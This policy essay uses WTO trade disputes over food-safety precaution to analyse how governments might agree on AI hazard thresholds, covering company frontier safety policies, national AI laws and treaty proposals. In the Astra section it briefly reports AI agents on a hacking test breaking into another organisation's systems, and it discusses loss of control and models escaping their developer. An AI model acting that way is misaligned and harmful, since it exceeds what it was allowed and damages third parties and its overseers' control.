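# What trade disputes over precaution teach about agreeing on AI hazard thresholds

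## The trade rules on health risks, and what an AI hazard threshold is

Governments agree rules for international trade and settle disputes about them through the World Trade Organization (WTO). One of its founding treaties, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement), covers national rules that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and disease. Since it came into force on 1 January 1995, governments with very different attitudes to risk have had to explain their safety rules to one another, sometimes before a tribunal.

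AI has more recently raised a similar problem. AI companies and some governments now set hazard thresholds, the points at which they will treat a model as dangerous enough to need extra safeguards or a halt. Companies word their thresholds differently, and no treaty sets a common one for governments. Governments that try to write one will disagree about how much risk to tolerate and what the evidence shows. The SPS disputes are a thirty-year written record of governments disagreeing about both.

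### Why governments wrote the SPS Agreement

The older trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, required governments to treat foreign and domestic goods alike, with an exception for measures necessary to protect life or health. The exception was briefly worded, and enforcement was weak because any member could block a ruling. Meanwhile, tariffs fell and other barriers replaced them. By 1986 nearly 90 percent of US food imports faced some non-tariff barrier, up from half in 1966, according to figures Victor cites in *Risk Management and the World Trading System*.

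Health rules can easily disguise protectionism because they are technical. The WTO Secretariat's 1998 introduction to the SPS Agreement, reprinted by Weiler, Arato and colleagues in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (2025), describes an unnecessary health restriction as "a particularly deceptive and difficult barrier to challenge". The negotiators left each government free to choose its level of health protection, but required it to give reasons for the rules it uses to reach that level. Governments quickly used their new right to complain, lodging ten complaints in the agreement's first three years. Under the GATT, there had been one panel on a food, animal or plant health rule in 47 years.

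### Six provisions and a mango

Suppose a fruit-growing island country bans imports of fresh mangoes to keep out a fly that breeds in them. Under the agreement, the ban is a "measure". The amount of risk the island will accept is its "appropriate level of protection", which it chooses itself. If a country that exports mangoes objects, most of the argument will be about six provisions.

Article 2.2 requires that a measure go no further than is necessary to protect health, rest on scientific principles and not stay in place without sufficient scientific evidence. The island therefore needs evidence that the fly travels in fresh mangoes, and it would struggle to justify extending the ban to tinned ones.

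Article 3 requires governments to base their measures on international standards where these exist, unless they can justify something stricter. If the international plant-health body has published a treatment for mangoes and the island simply adopts it, the agreement presumes that the island's rule is lawful. (For food, the body that writes the standards is the Codex Alimentarius Commission.)

Article 5.1 requires a measure to be based on an assessment of the risk. For a pest, this means evaluating how likely the fly is to arrive, establish itself and spread under each rule the island might adopt, and what damage would follow. For food additives and contaminants, the definition of risk assessment refers to the "potential for adverse effects" and does not mention likelihood.

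Under Article 5.5, a government must avoid arbitrary differences in the protection it demands in different situations if those differences amount to discrimination or a disguised trade barrier. The island will struggle to justify banning foreign mangoes, which compete with its own growers, while letting in papayas that carry the same fly.

Article 5.6 requires that a measure restrict trade no more than is needed to achieve the chosen level of protection. Under a footnote to the article, the ban fails if another measure is reasonably available, achieves the island's own level of protection and restricts trade significantly less. A hot-water dip that kills the eggs might qualify. The Secretariat's introduction gives a similar example, in which the goods are treated instead of banned.

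Article 5.7 allows a government to act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, provided that it looks for the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. If scientists have only just discovered the fly and nobody knows whether it breeds in mangoes, the island may ban the fruit based on the information it has, but it must then try to find out whether the fly breeds in it.

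Victor reads these provisions as letting a government either adopt the international standard and be safe from challenge, or depart from it and satisfy Article 5. Either way, almost all the constraints apply to the measure. Only Article 5.5 directly constrains the level of protection, and it tests only whether the government is consistent with itself. Victor thinks this limited constraint on the level of protection made the agreement possible, since it spared governments "the politically impossible task of harmonization".

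The SPS Agreement does not apply to rules on AI. An annex limits it to risks from pests, diseases, and additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food and feed, so it does not cover environmental protection in general, animal welfare or the capabilities of AI models. A separate WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade, covers technical regulations on any subject, but it applies different tests and accepts national security as a reason for a rule. People drafting AI rules can still learn from disputes under the SPS Agreement. The best-known are beef hormones (1998), Australian salmon (1998), Japanese apples (2003) and the second round of the hormones case (2008).

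### How a dispute runs

Only governments can bring a case, so a mango exporter with a grievance has to persuade its own government to take it up. That government can start by asking for an explanation, since Article 5.8 entitles it to one for any measure that hurts its exports and departs from an international standard.

If the explanation does not satisfy the complaining government, the formal procedure starts with consultations. The WTO's *A unique contribution*, a guide for the general public, gives these up to 60 days. Many cases end there, and by July 2005 only about 130 of nearly 332 had gone through the full panel process. If talks fail, the complaining government asks the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, to set up a panel. The other side can refuse once, as the United States did on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding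 additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At a second meeting, only a consensus against the panel can stop it.

A panel has three members, occasionally five. It hears both sides, and if an SPS case raises scientific questions, it should take advice from experts it chooses in consultation with the parties. It is meant to report within six months. Either side may then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing body of seven members, three of whom hear each case. Appeals are limited to points of law, so the panel's reading of the evidence is largely final. A report takes effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The whole process is supposed to take a year, or fifteen months with an appeal.

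The loser must then bring its measure into line, within a "reasonable period of time" if it cannot do so at once. If it fails, it has to negotiate compensation, such as lower tariffs on goods the other side cares about. If 20 days of negotiation bring no agreement, the winner may ask permission to impose limited trade sanctions, normally in the same sector as the dispute. The process ends there, and only the island can repeal its ban.

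The appeal stage no longer works. According to the EU (2026), binding two-stage settlement has not been guaranteed since 11 December 2019. All seven seats on the Appellate Body are now vacant because the United States will not agree to fill them. At the November 2026 meeting, it rejected a proposal to start appointments for the 102nd time, although 132 members had sponsored it. It argues that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that are not in the agreements. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but nobody can hear the appeal, so the ruling stays pending. Kanth reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) that the United States did this in February over its clean-energy tax credits. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead.

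### Precaution, weak and strong

Much of the argument in SPS cases and in AI policy is about the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious possible harm before the science is settled. People use the phrase for two quite different positions.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, roughly as the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment puts it, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. This permits a government to act but leaves open how far it should go. The strong form shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to sell the product or carry on the activity, who must show that it is acceptably safe before being allowed to proceed. Under the weak form, the island may stop mangoes while it studies the new fly, whereas under the strong form it would stop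 every fruit whose exporter had not yet shown it to be free of pests.

The usual objection to the weak form is that hardly anyone disagrees with it, so it settles little. Critics of the strong form say that nobody can prove a negative, and that forbidding things also does harm, sometimes including deaths.

Article 5.7 is close to the weak form, but it adds a duty to do the research. According to the Secretariat's introduction, precaution also appears in the safety margins that assessors routinely build in and in each government's freedom to accept very little risk. The strong form is hard to reconcile with Article 2.2, which requires evidence for the restriction.

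### Three kinds of AI threshold

A **compute threshold** is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can calculate this number before the model exists, which no other kind of threshold allows, but it is only a rough proxy for danger. Companies tend to treat it as a legal trigger. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal compute thresholds, while the company's own safety policy does not.

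A **capability threshold** describes something a model can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has one for cyberattacks that it labels Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can, without human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also meets the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

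A **risk threshold** is defined by how probable a harm is or how much of it to expect. In its pure form it would be a figure, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. AI companies seldom set such figures. Google DeepMind partly follows this approach in a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches when the help it gives to "low to medium resourced actors" results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". The definition does not include how much additional harm is required or how large "severe" is.

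Different kinds of threshold can work together. The EU AI Act uses a compute threshold to help decide which developers have extra duties. The Act's code of practice then has those developers define risk tiers by what their models can do, and they may also add estimates of risk.

Crossing a threshold matters because it obliges the developer to take further steps. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model that reaches High, the lower threshold, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. These requirements are close to the strong form of precaution, but the developer may go ahead with a model that stays below the thresholds. OpenAI also makes these judgments itself. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership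 decides, and a committee of the board has oversight.

The Critical threshold had its first real use in the summer of 2026, with a model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that Astra might qualify, and began to require monitoring whenever the model ran with tools. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the threshold and that its most advanced cyber functions would go first to a small group of testers. The extra monitoring had started more than three weeks before the company was sure. It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused, because OpenAI was also reacting to a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into another organisation's systems. A two-week pause in some training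 followed that incident.

Capability thresholds are the common currency of company policies. The evaluation group METR found them in 9 of the 12 published policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025); the exceptions were Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The agreement is looser than that count suggests. These are the wordings for help with biological and similar weapons, as they stood in December 2025:

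| Company and level | Who gets the help | Compared with what | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
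| Microsoft, High | An expert, or someone with, say, a science education | Not stated | Expert: a novel threat. Others: a known one |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Not stated | Develop a biological weapon |

The third column may matter most, because "uplift", the improvement a model makes to someone's chance of causing harm, depends on what that person would otherwise have had. A new model might help a biology student a good deal, but no more than chatbots already on the market do. Under OpenAI's wording, that model could still cross the threshold, because the comparison is with 2021. Meta defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so the same model might well fall below them.

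The wording of these thresholds also changes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The company rewrote the whole document in February 2026, after METR's count. Readers then noticed that its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress could mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April the company clarified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities. In May, according to Anthropic's change log (2026), it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. If a government had copied the February text into law, by June it would have been enforcing two definitions that Anthropic had since replaced.

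## Finding out where the parties really differ

Suppose the mango island has a neighbour with the same climate and crop. The island bans foreign mangoes because of the fly, and the neighbour lets them in. The two rules don't show why the governments chose differently. The island's scientists may think the fly more likely to arrive, its government may mind an infestation more, or it may expect exporters to prove their fruit clean before letting it in. Governments negotiating a common threshold for AI need to know which explanation applies, because research can settle how likely the fly is to arrive but not how much an infestation matters.

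### Facts, appetite and burden of proof

Decision theory offers a simple way to separate the explanations. A government deciding whether to hold back an AI model can make two mistakes. It can hold back a safe model (a false positive) or let out a harmful one (a false negative). Suppose it thinks that letting out a harmful model would cost 99 times as much as holding back a safe one. If p is the chance that the model is harmful, the government does better to hold it back when

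99 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true for any p above 1 percent. For a government that puts the ratio at 19 instead of 99, the cut-off is 5 percent.

Suppose both governments assess the same model. If they agree that p is 3 percent, the one with the 1 percent cut-off holds the model back and the other releases it. They differ about risk appetite, so further tests of the model won't settle the disagreement. If both use the 1 percent cut-off, but one government's scientists estimate p at 3 percent and the other's at 0.3 percent, they disagree about facts. If they share the cut-off and agree that the evidence fits anything from 0.3 to 3 percent, they can still differ about the burden of proof. One may hold the model back until the developer shows that p is below 1 percent, while the other allows it until somebody shows that p is above 1 percent.

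A negotiator can find out whether a dispute is about evidence by first asking the other government, "What would you do if our estimate turned out to be right?" A government that would keep its rule anyway is not relying on its own estimate. A second question, "What finding would make you change the rule?", is harder to evade. If the government can name a finding, the dispute is at least partly about evidence, and the two sides can plan a study.

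A government that fears a rival will overtake it counts losing its lead as a drawback of holding a model back, so it sets a higher hazard threshold even if it is as worried about the harm as other governments are. To outsiders, it looks more willing to accept risk. Negotiators can ask whether it would accept the rule if its rival were also bound and it could verify the rival's compliance. In food trade, the equivalent motive is protecting local growers.

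Governments will not always answer candidly. The SPS Agreement lets each government choose its own level of protection, which gives it a reason to say that its whole rule reflects how much risk it will accept. Comparing what a government says with what it does about other risks is therefore useful, and researchers have done this on a large scale for Europe and the United States.

### Is Europe more cautious than America?

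David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, thinks the common view that Europeans regulate early and Americans wait for proof has been true only since about 1990. In The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary of his book of that name, he argues that from 1960 to 1990 American health, safety and environmental rules were more likely to be the strict ones, for example on pesticides, car emissions and new drugs. After that the EU took the lead, banning hormones in beef, restricting genetically modified crops and passing a comprehensive law on chemicals.

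Vogel gives three causes for the difference. First, public alarm about risks has been more frequent and louder in Europe. Second, American politicians split along party lines over regulation, while conservative politicians in Europe often supported strict rules. A summary from the Scholars Strategy Network adds that three "green" countries, Sweden, Finland and Austria, joined the EU in 1995, the year Republicans took over Congress. Third, American courts and agencies increasingly demanded a stringent risk assessment before any new rule, which guards against false positives. Europeans, after several failures that they blamed on lax rules, adopted the precautionary principle to guard against false negatives. So on Vogel's account the two sides came to differ over the burden of proof as well as over their appetite for risk.

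Vogel built his case on well-known examples, whereas Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, used a random sample. They collected 403 lists of risks, mostly from academic studies of how people perceive danger, reduced nearly 12,000 entries to 2,878 distinct risks, such as nuclear power and police work, and drew 100 at random. Two researchers separately judged whose rules on each risk were stricter in every year from 1970 to 2004, scoring +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States and 0 for a tie or when they could not tell. They settled their differences by discussion. They also rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3, so that the team could give less weight to less certain scores.

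Averaged over all the risks and years, the weighted score was 0.04 and the unweighted score −0.02. Neither is significantly different from zero. The nine food and agriculture risks, the kind that the SPS Agreement deals with, showed no significant difference either. The 100 risks followed these patterns:

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
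| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards a stricter Europe | 21 |
| Shift towards a stricter United States | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complex | 12 |

Scores moved slightly in the direction Vogel describes. Between the first five years and the last five, the average score rose by 0.06 weighted and 0.12 unweighted, about the same as if three to six risks in a hundred had switched from a stricter United States to a stricter Europe. The weighted rise is smaller than the average difference between the two researchers' weighted scores, which was 0.10, although both found the same drift after 1990. Hammitt and colleagues also point out that old American rules were easier for them to find than old European ones, which could produce an apparent shift by itself.

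The study has other limits, which its authors state. They scored rules as written and did not look at enforcement. A slightly stricter rule counted the same as a far stricter one. They had no information on 12 of the 33 risks in the "equal" row and scored them as ties by default.

Vogel and another critic, Adam Burgess, objected that the sample treats trivial and grave risks alike, and that weighting by importance would show a bigger shift towards Europe being stricter. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) reply that the two biggest killers in either side's case studies are tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, and that the United States has been stricter on both since 1990. They add that Vogel's full reversal, from a stricter United States to a stricter Europe, happened for only five of their 100 risks. Vogel had said he meant only important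 risks caused by business, but about 80 of the 100 have business causes, and the five are only 6 percent of those.

The reply is good on tobacco but weaker on the arithmetic. Wiener and colleagues write as if only 5 or 6 percent of the risks had moved towards Europe, but their earlier count shows 21 that did, against 14 that moved the other way. Nobody has weighted the whole sample by importance, so the critics' conjecture remains untested. Wiener and colleagues make a stronger case against Vogel's method, since he chose cases he found salient and we cannot tell how typical those are. They also question his procedural explanation, because presidents Carter and Reagan had ordered agencies to assess the costs and benefits of new rules at least ten years before the supposed turning point.

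The two camps mostly agree on the risks they both studied. Both find that Europe has been stricter than the United States since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, chemicals and climate change. They disagree about mad cow disease. Wiener and colleagues judge the United States stricter there, citing its limits on blood donation as well as on British beef. Both camps reject the idea of a fixed national temperament.

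This limits how far anyone can generalise from trade disputes. Countries litigate when their rules differ and money is at stake, so the famous cases over hormones and modified crops involve hazards that Europe really did regulate more strictly. A diplomat who knew only those cases would expect too much caution from Europe and too little from the other side. It is safer to compare the parties one hazard at a time, and AI needs its own comparison because the sample ends in 2004.

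### What governments now ask of AI developers

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes the 10^25 FLOP mark must notify the European Commission. The developer can argue against the extra duties that follow, but must make the case itself. The Commission can also impose those duties on a model below the mark. The Act's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. According to Henry Papadatos's commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the code requires companies to set risk tiers, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and have outsiders evaluate their models, among other things. Companies choose how much risk is acceptable. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

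California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure, and puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers must publish the capability thresholds they use to look for such risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures but gives developers less time to report incidents.

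SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for the harm but not for its probability, which need only be "foreseeable and material". Two developers could therefore agree on what a test result means and still disagree about whether the law covers it.

**The US federal government.** Federal practice in 2026 is harder to describe because the government has gone further than its rules. In June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. In September six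 companies signed a voluntary accord with the president. They have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

**China.** The most detailed Chinese texts on extreme risks are guidance. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's site, reports that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has a framework with a separate tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP. Another framework, by the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and the consultancy Concordia, calls for testing extreme capabilities before release. China's binding rules have a different trigger. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people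 to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

Britain has proposed principles but has no threshold in law. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office sets out a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote the compact when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

| | What triggers a duty | Who judges | What follows |
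|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Training above 10^25 FLOP | The Commission decides which models count; the company sets its acceptable risk | Risk assessment, outside evaluation, incident reports in 2 to 15 days, fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | The company, by thresholds it publishes | A published safety framework, incident reports in 15 days, fines up to $1 million |
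| New York, RAISE Act | Training above 10^26 FLOP | The company, with state oversight | Incident reports in about 72 hours |
| US federal government | Voluntary for "covered" models; export controls in one case | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days' access before release; withdrawal in June 2026 |
| China | For guidance, about 10^26 FLOP; for binding rules, influence on public opinion | Companies for the guidance, regulators for the binding rules | Testing before release; security assessment and registration |
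| UK | None yet | "Independent checks" proposed | Disclosure proposed |

The EU has the lowest compute threshold and the largest fines, which fits its reputation for precaution, but other details do not. Papadatos notes that the EU code doesn't cover models a company uses only internally. He calls this a crucial gap, since a developer could lose control of a model it never released. California's law does cover internal use, and large developers must send summaries of the risks they find there to the state. The most drastic government action in the table, the forced withdrawal in June, came from an administration that opposes licensing. Hammitt and colleagues found a similar pattern for older risks, with each side strict about particular things.

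### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have agreed to talk about AI but so far on little else. They began in May, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one concerns "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed on the new name. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" for AI as a whole, so the difference may be harmless,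 but a treaty would have to define the technology it covers.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The alert channel was less developed. Two days before the summit, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. Such a channel needs its own threshold, because if the two sides have different ideas of a serious incident, one will not report something the other would want to know about.

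BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed at Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the firmest commitment from the talks, and it needs no capability threshold.

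They remain far apart. That same week, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had just tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

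### Appetite, evidence or rivalry?

According to GCSP's piece, the major powers already agree on the gravest dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. The EU code's list is nearly the same. But a shared list of dangers is far from an agreed threshold, and the remaining gaps have different causes.

The difference between the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds is mostly about evidence rather than appetite for risk. Both figures are proxies, and the right one changes as training methods improve. Test results for models trained between the two thresholds would help resolve the difference. The EU and the US federal government also differ on who bears the burden of proof once a model crosses the threshold, and they would still differ if they agreed on the number. The EU expects the developer to show that its model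 does not need the extra duties, whereas the federal government leaves developers free until it decides to intervene.

Loss of control is the clearest disagreement about evidence. GCSP's piece calls it the most debated of the four dangers and acknowledges that the science is uncertain. The disagreement over manipulation is also about what legislators are willing to tolerate. The EU code covers manipulation, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not. Better measurements of how persuasive a model is would inform that choice, but legislators would still have to decide whether persuasion belongs with weapons and cyberattacks.

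Risk appetite is hard to compare because none of the laws and proposals in the table gives an acceptable probability of disaster. But Washington and Beijing both want to keep developing AI. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, says that both leaders rebuffed calls from within the American industry to slow down. They may be relaxed about the danger, or each may fear slowing down alone.

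Trump's own explanation points to rivalry. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. If he means it, better evidence of danger would only partly sway him, because he would still object to losing the lead. A limit that also bound China would ease that objection, provided he could tell whether China was complying. Exchanging test methods, as Bessent proposes, would help with disputes over evidence but would not show either government what the other was training.

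## Deciding what the agreement should restrain: too much caution, too little, or both

A limit that bound both the United States and China would set a minimum level of caution, which either could exceed. The SPS Agreement sets no such minimum. It restrains governments that protect too much but not those that protect too little. In *United States* (2008), its report on the second round of the hormones dispute, the WTO Appellate Body wrote that governments have the right to take health measures but "are not required to do so". A government that studies a risk and decides to accept it breaks no rule, but one whose study finds no ascertainable risk is not allowed to take a health measure.

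This suits the food trade because an importing country can stop goods at its border. If the mango island's neighbour lets the fly in, the neighbour's own growers suffer most, and the island can go on refusing the neighbour's fruit. But the fly can also cross the water on the wind, and the SPS Agreement gives the island no way to complain about a neighbour that let an infestation grow.

Border controls protect a country much less from AI. A person in a strict country can often reach a foreign model over the internet. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), that person can download the model and keep it. An attacker in a lax country can also use a model to break into a hospital's computers in a strict one, and the strict country's own ban on the model does little to prevent this.

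### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Take the government with the 1 percent cut-off, which counts a harmful release as 99 times as costly as holding back a safe model. Suppose two-thirds of the harm would fall on other countries, and the government counts only its own third. It now holds the model back when

33 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

so its cut-off rises to 2.9 percent. Its appetite for risk hasn't changed, but it is passing part of the risk to people who have no say in its decisions.

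The losses from caution can also fall abroad. If the developer is foreign, the government's own citizens may bear only a quarter of the loss from holding back a safe model. The government then compares 99 × p with 0.25 × (1 − p) and blocks the model at any p above 0.25 percent, while still allowing domestic models up to 1 percent. Even a government that is honest about safety will be too lax if it ignores harm abroad and too strict with foreign developers if it ignores losses abroad.

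A minimum standard alone would address too little caution. Cautious governments would give up little by signing, since they could still set stricter rules. But any of them could keep blocking foreign models on a pretext.

An agreement that only limits how cautious governments may be would follow the design of the SPS Agreement, which has thirty years of rulings behind it. It would restrain some restrictions that use safety as a pretext, but it would do nothing about a government that lets its companies release whatever they like, which is the more serious failure for AI.

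An agreement that sets both a minimum and a maximum level of caution takes longer to negotiate, and could let a tribunal strike down precautions that later prove justified. But the maximum gives a government that fears foreign markets will shut out its companies one less reason to refuse the minimum. Setting both seems worthwhile if the maximum is narrow. It should forbid only the unequal treatment of equal dangers, and leave each government to decide how careful to be above the minimum.

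### Two proposals for a minimum

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes the milder proposal, a common floor for companies' thresholds and a shared way of measuring whether a model has crossed it. Any company could still set stricter thresholds. The proposal is a response to competitive pressure, which arises because companies' thresholds are hard to compare. A company with weak thresholds can claim to match its rivals' safety commitments, and the rivals then feel pressure to loosen theirs. Governments could use the same design in a treaty by holding their own companies to the floor.

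The companies' thresholds are closer for some dangers than for others. On cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common floor is feasible. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at the other two companies, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold, although the company still tests for the ability. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a floor based on the observed rate of progress, which fits the wording of all three companies. For biological weapons, one of the dangers the major powers most readily agree about, they decline to give a number because the evidence is too thin, so a treaty could not yet contain a defensible figure.

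Their cyber estimates depend on inputs they chose for illustration, such as how many attacks AI would add. The floor would also need an auditor with real powers, and no such body exists. A floor could also become the norm, if stricter companies relaxed to the agreed level and said that they met the international standard. But a floor also protects strict companies from rivals who would undercut them, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

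Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Under the draft treaty, a developer needs no permission to train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the training. Training above 10^24 is illegal. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a ban on post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23.

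The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute that triggers the EU's extra duties. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, both exceed it. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

To enforce this, the draft obliges governments to move any cluster of more than 16 H100s (a leading AI chip of 2023) or their equivalent into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at about half their peak speed, they do roughly 1.6 × 10^16 calculations a second, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only a week to reach 10^22. The rule on clusters therefore makes the ban hard to evade, but the duty to report smaller training runs still depends partly on developers' honesty.

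Scher and colleagues also give the simplest argument for a minimum standard that covers everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

The treaty's proponents acknowledge that it would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and open some new routes to authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as intolerable. Readers who put the chance far lower, or who expect researchers to solve the safety problems as the models improve, will find the drawbacks too great whatever FLOP figures the treaty uses.

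Scher and colleagues also concede that nobody knows how much computing power produces a dangerous model, and that better algorithms make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable every year. They would let a technical body revise the thresholds and would restrict research into better training methods. The treaty would then cover what scientists work on, which is far harder for inspectors to check than the number of chips.

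MIRI admits that political will is another obstacle because it is currently missing, but argues that it can appear suddenly, for instance after a near miss. MIRI also sketches a gradual route, which begins with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs would follow, before anyone negotiates limits. The American and Chinese governments have started on the early part of this route by planning an incident channel.

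Even this treaty sets something like a maximum on caution. It allows a party to act against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military force. The party must publish its reasons, limit the damage and stop when the danger ends. The treaty's council, initially the United States and China, reviews whether any use of force was necessary and proportionate. A treaty that lets governments act against one another for the sake of safety needs some way to check that safety is their real reason.

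### Telling caution from protection

The SPS Agreement's main tool for this is Article 5.5. In the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the first hormones ruling, the Appellate Body split it into three elements, all of which a complaining government must show:

1. The defending government has set different levels of protection in different but comparable situations.
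2. The differences are arbitrary or unjustifiable.
3. They result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

Inconsistency alone does not break any rule. Governments deal with risks as they arise, over many years, so the Appellate Body did not expect the results to be perfectly consistent. An arbitrary difference is only a "warning" that the health rule may be a disguised trade barrier.

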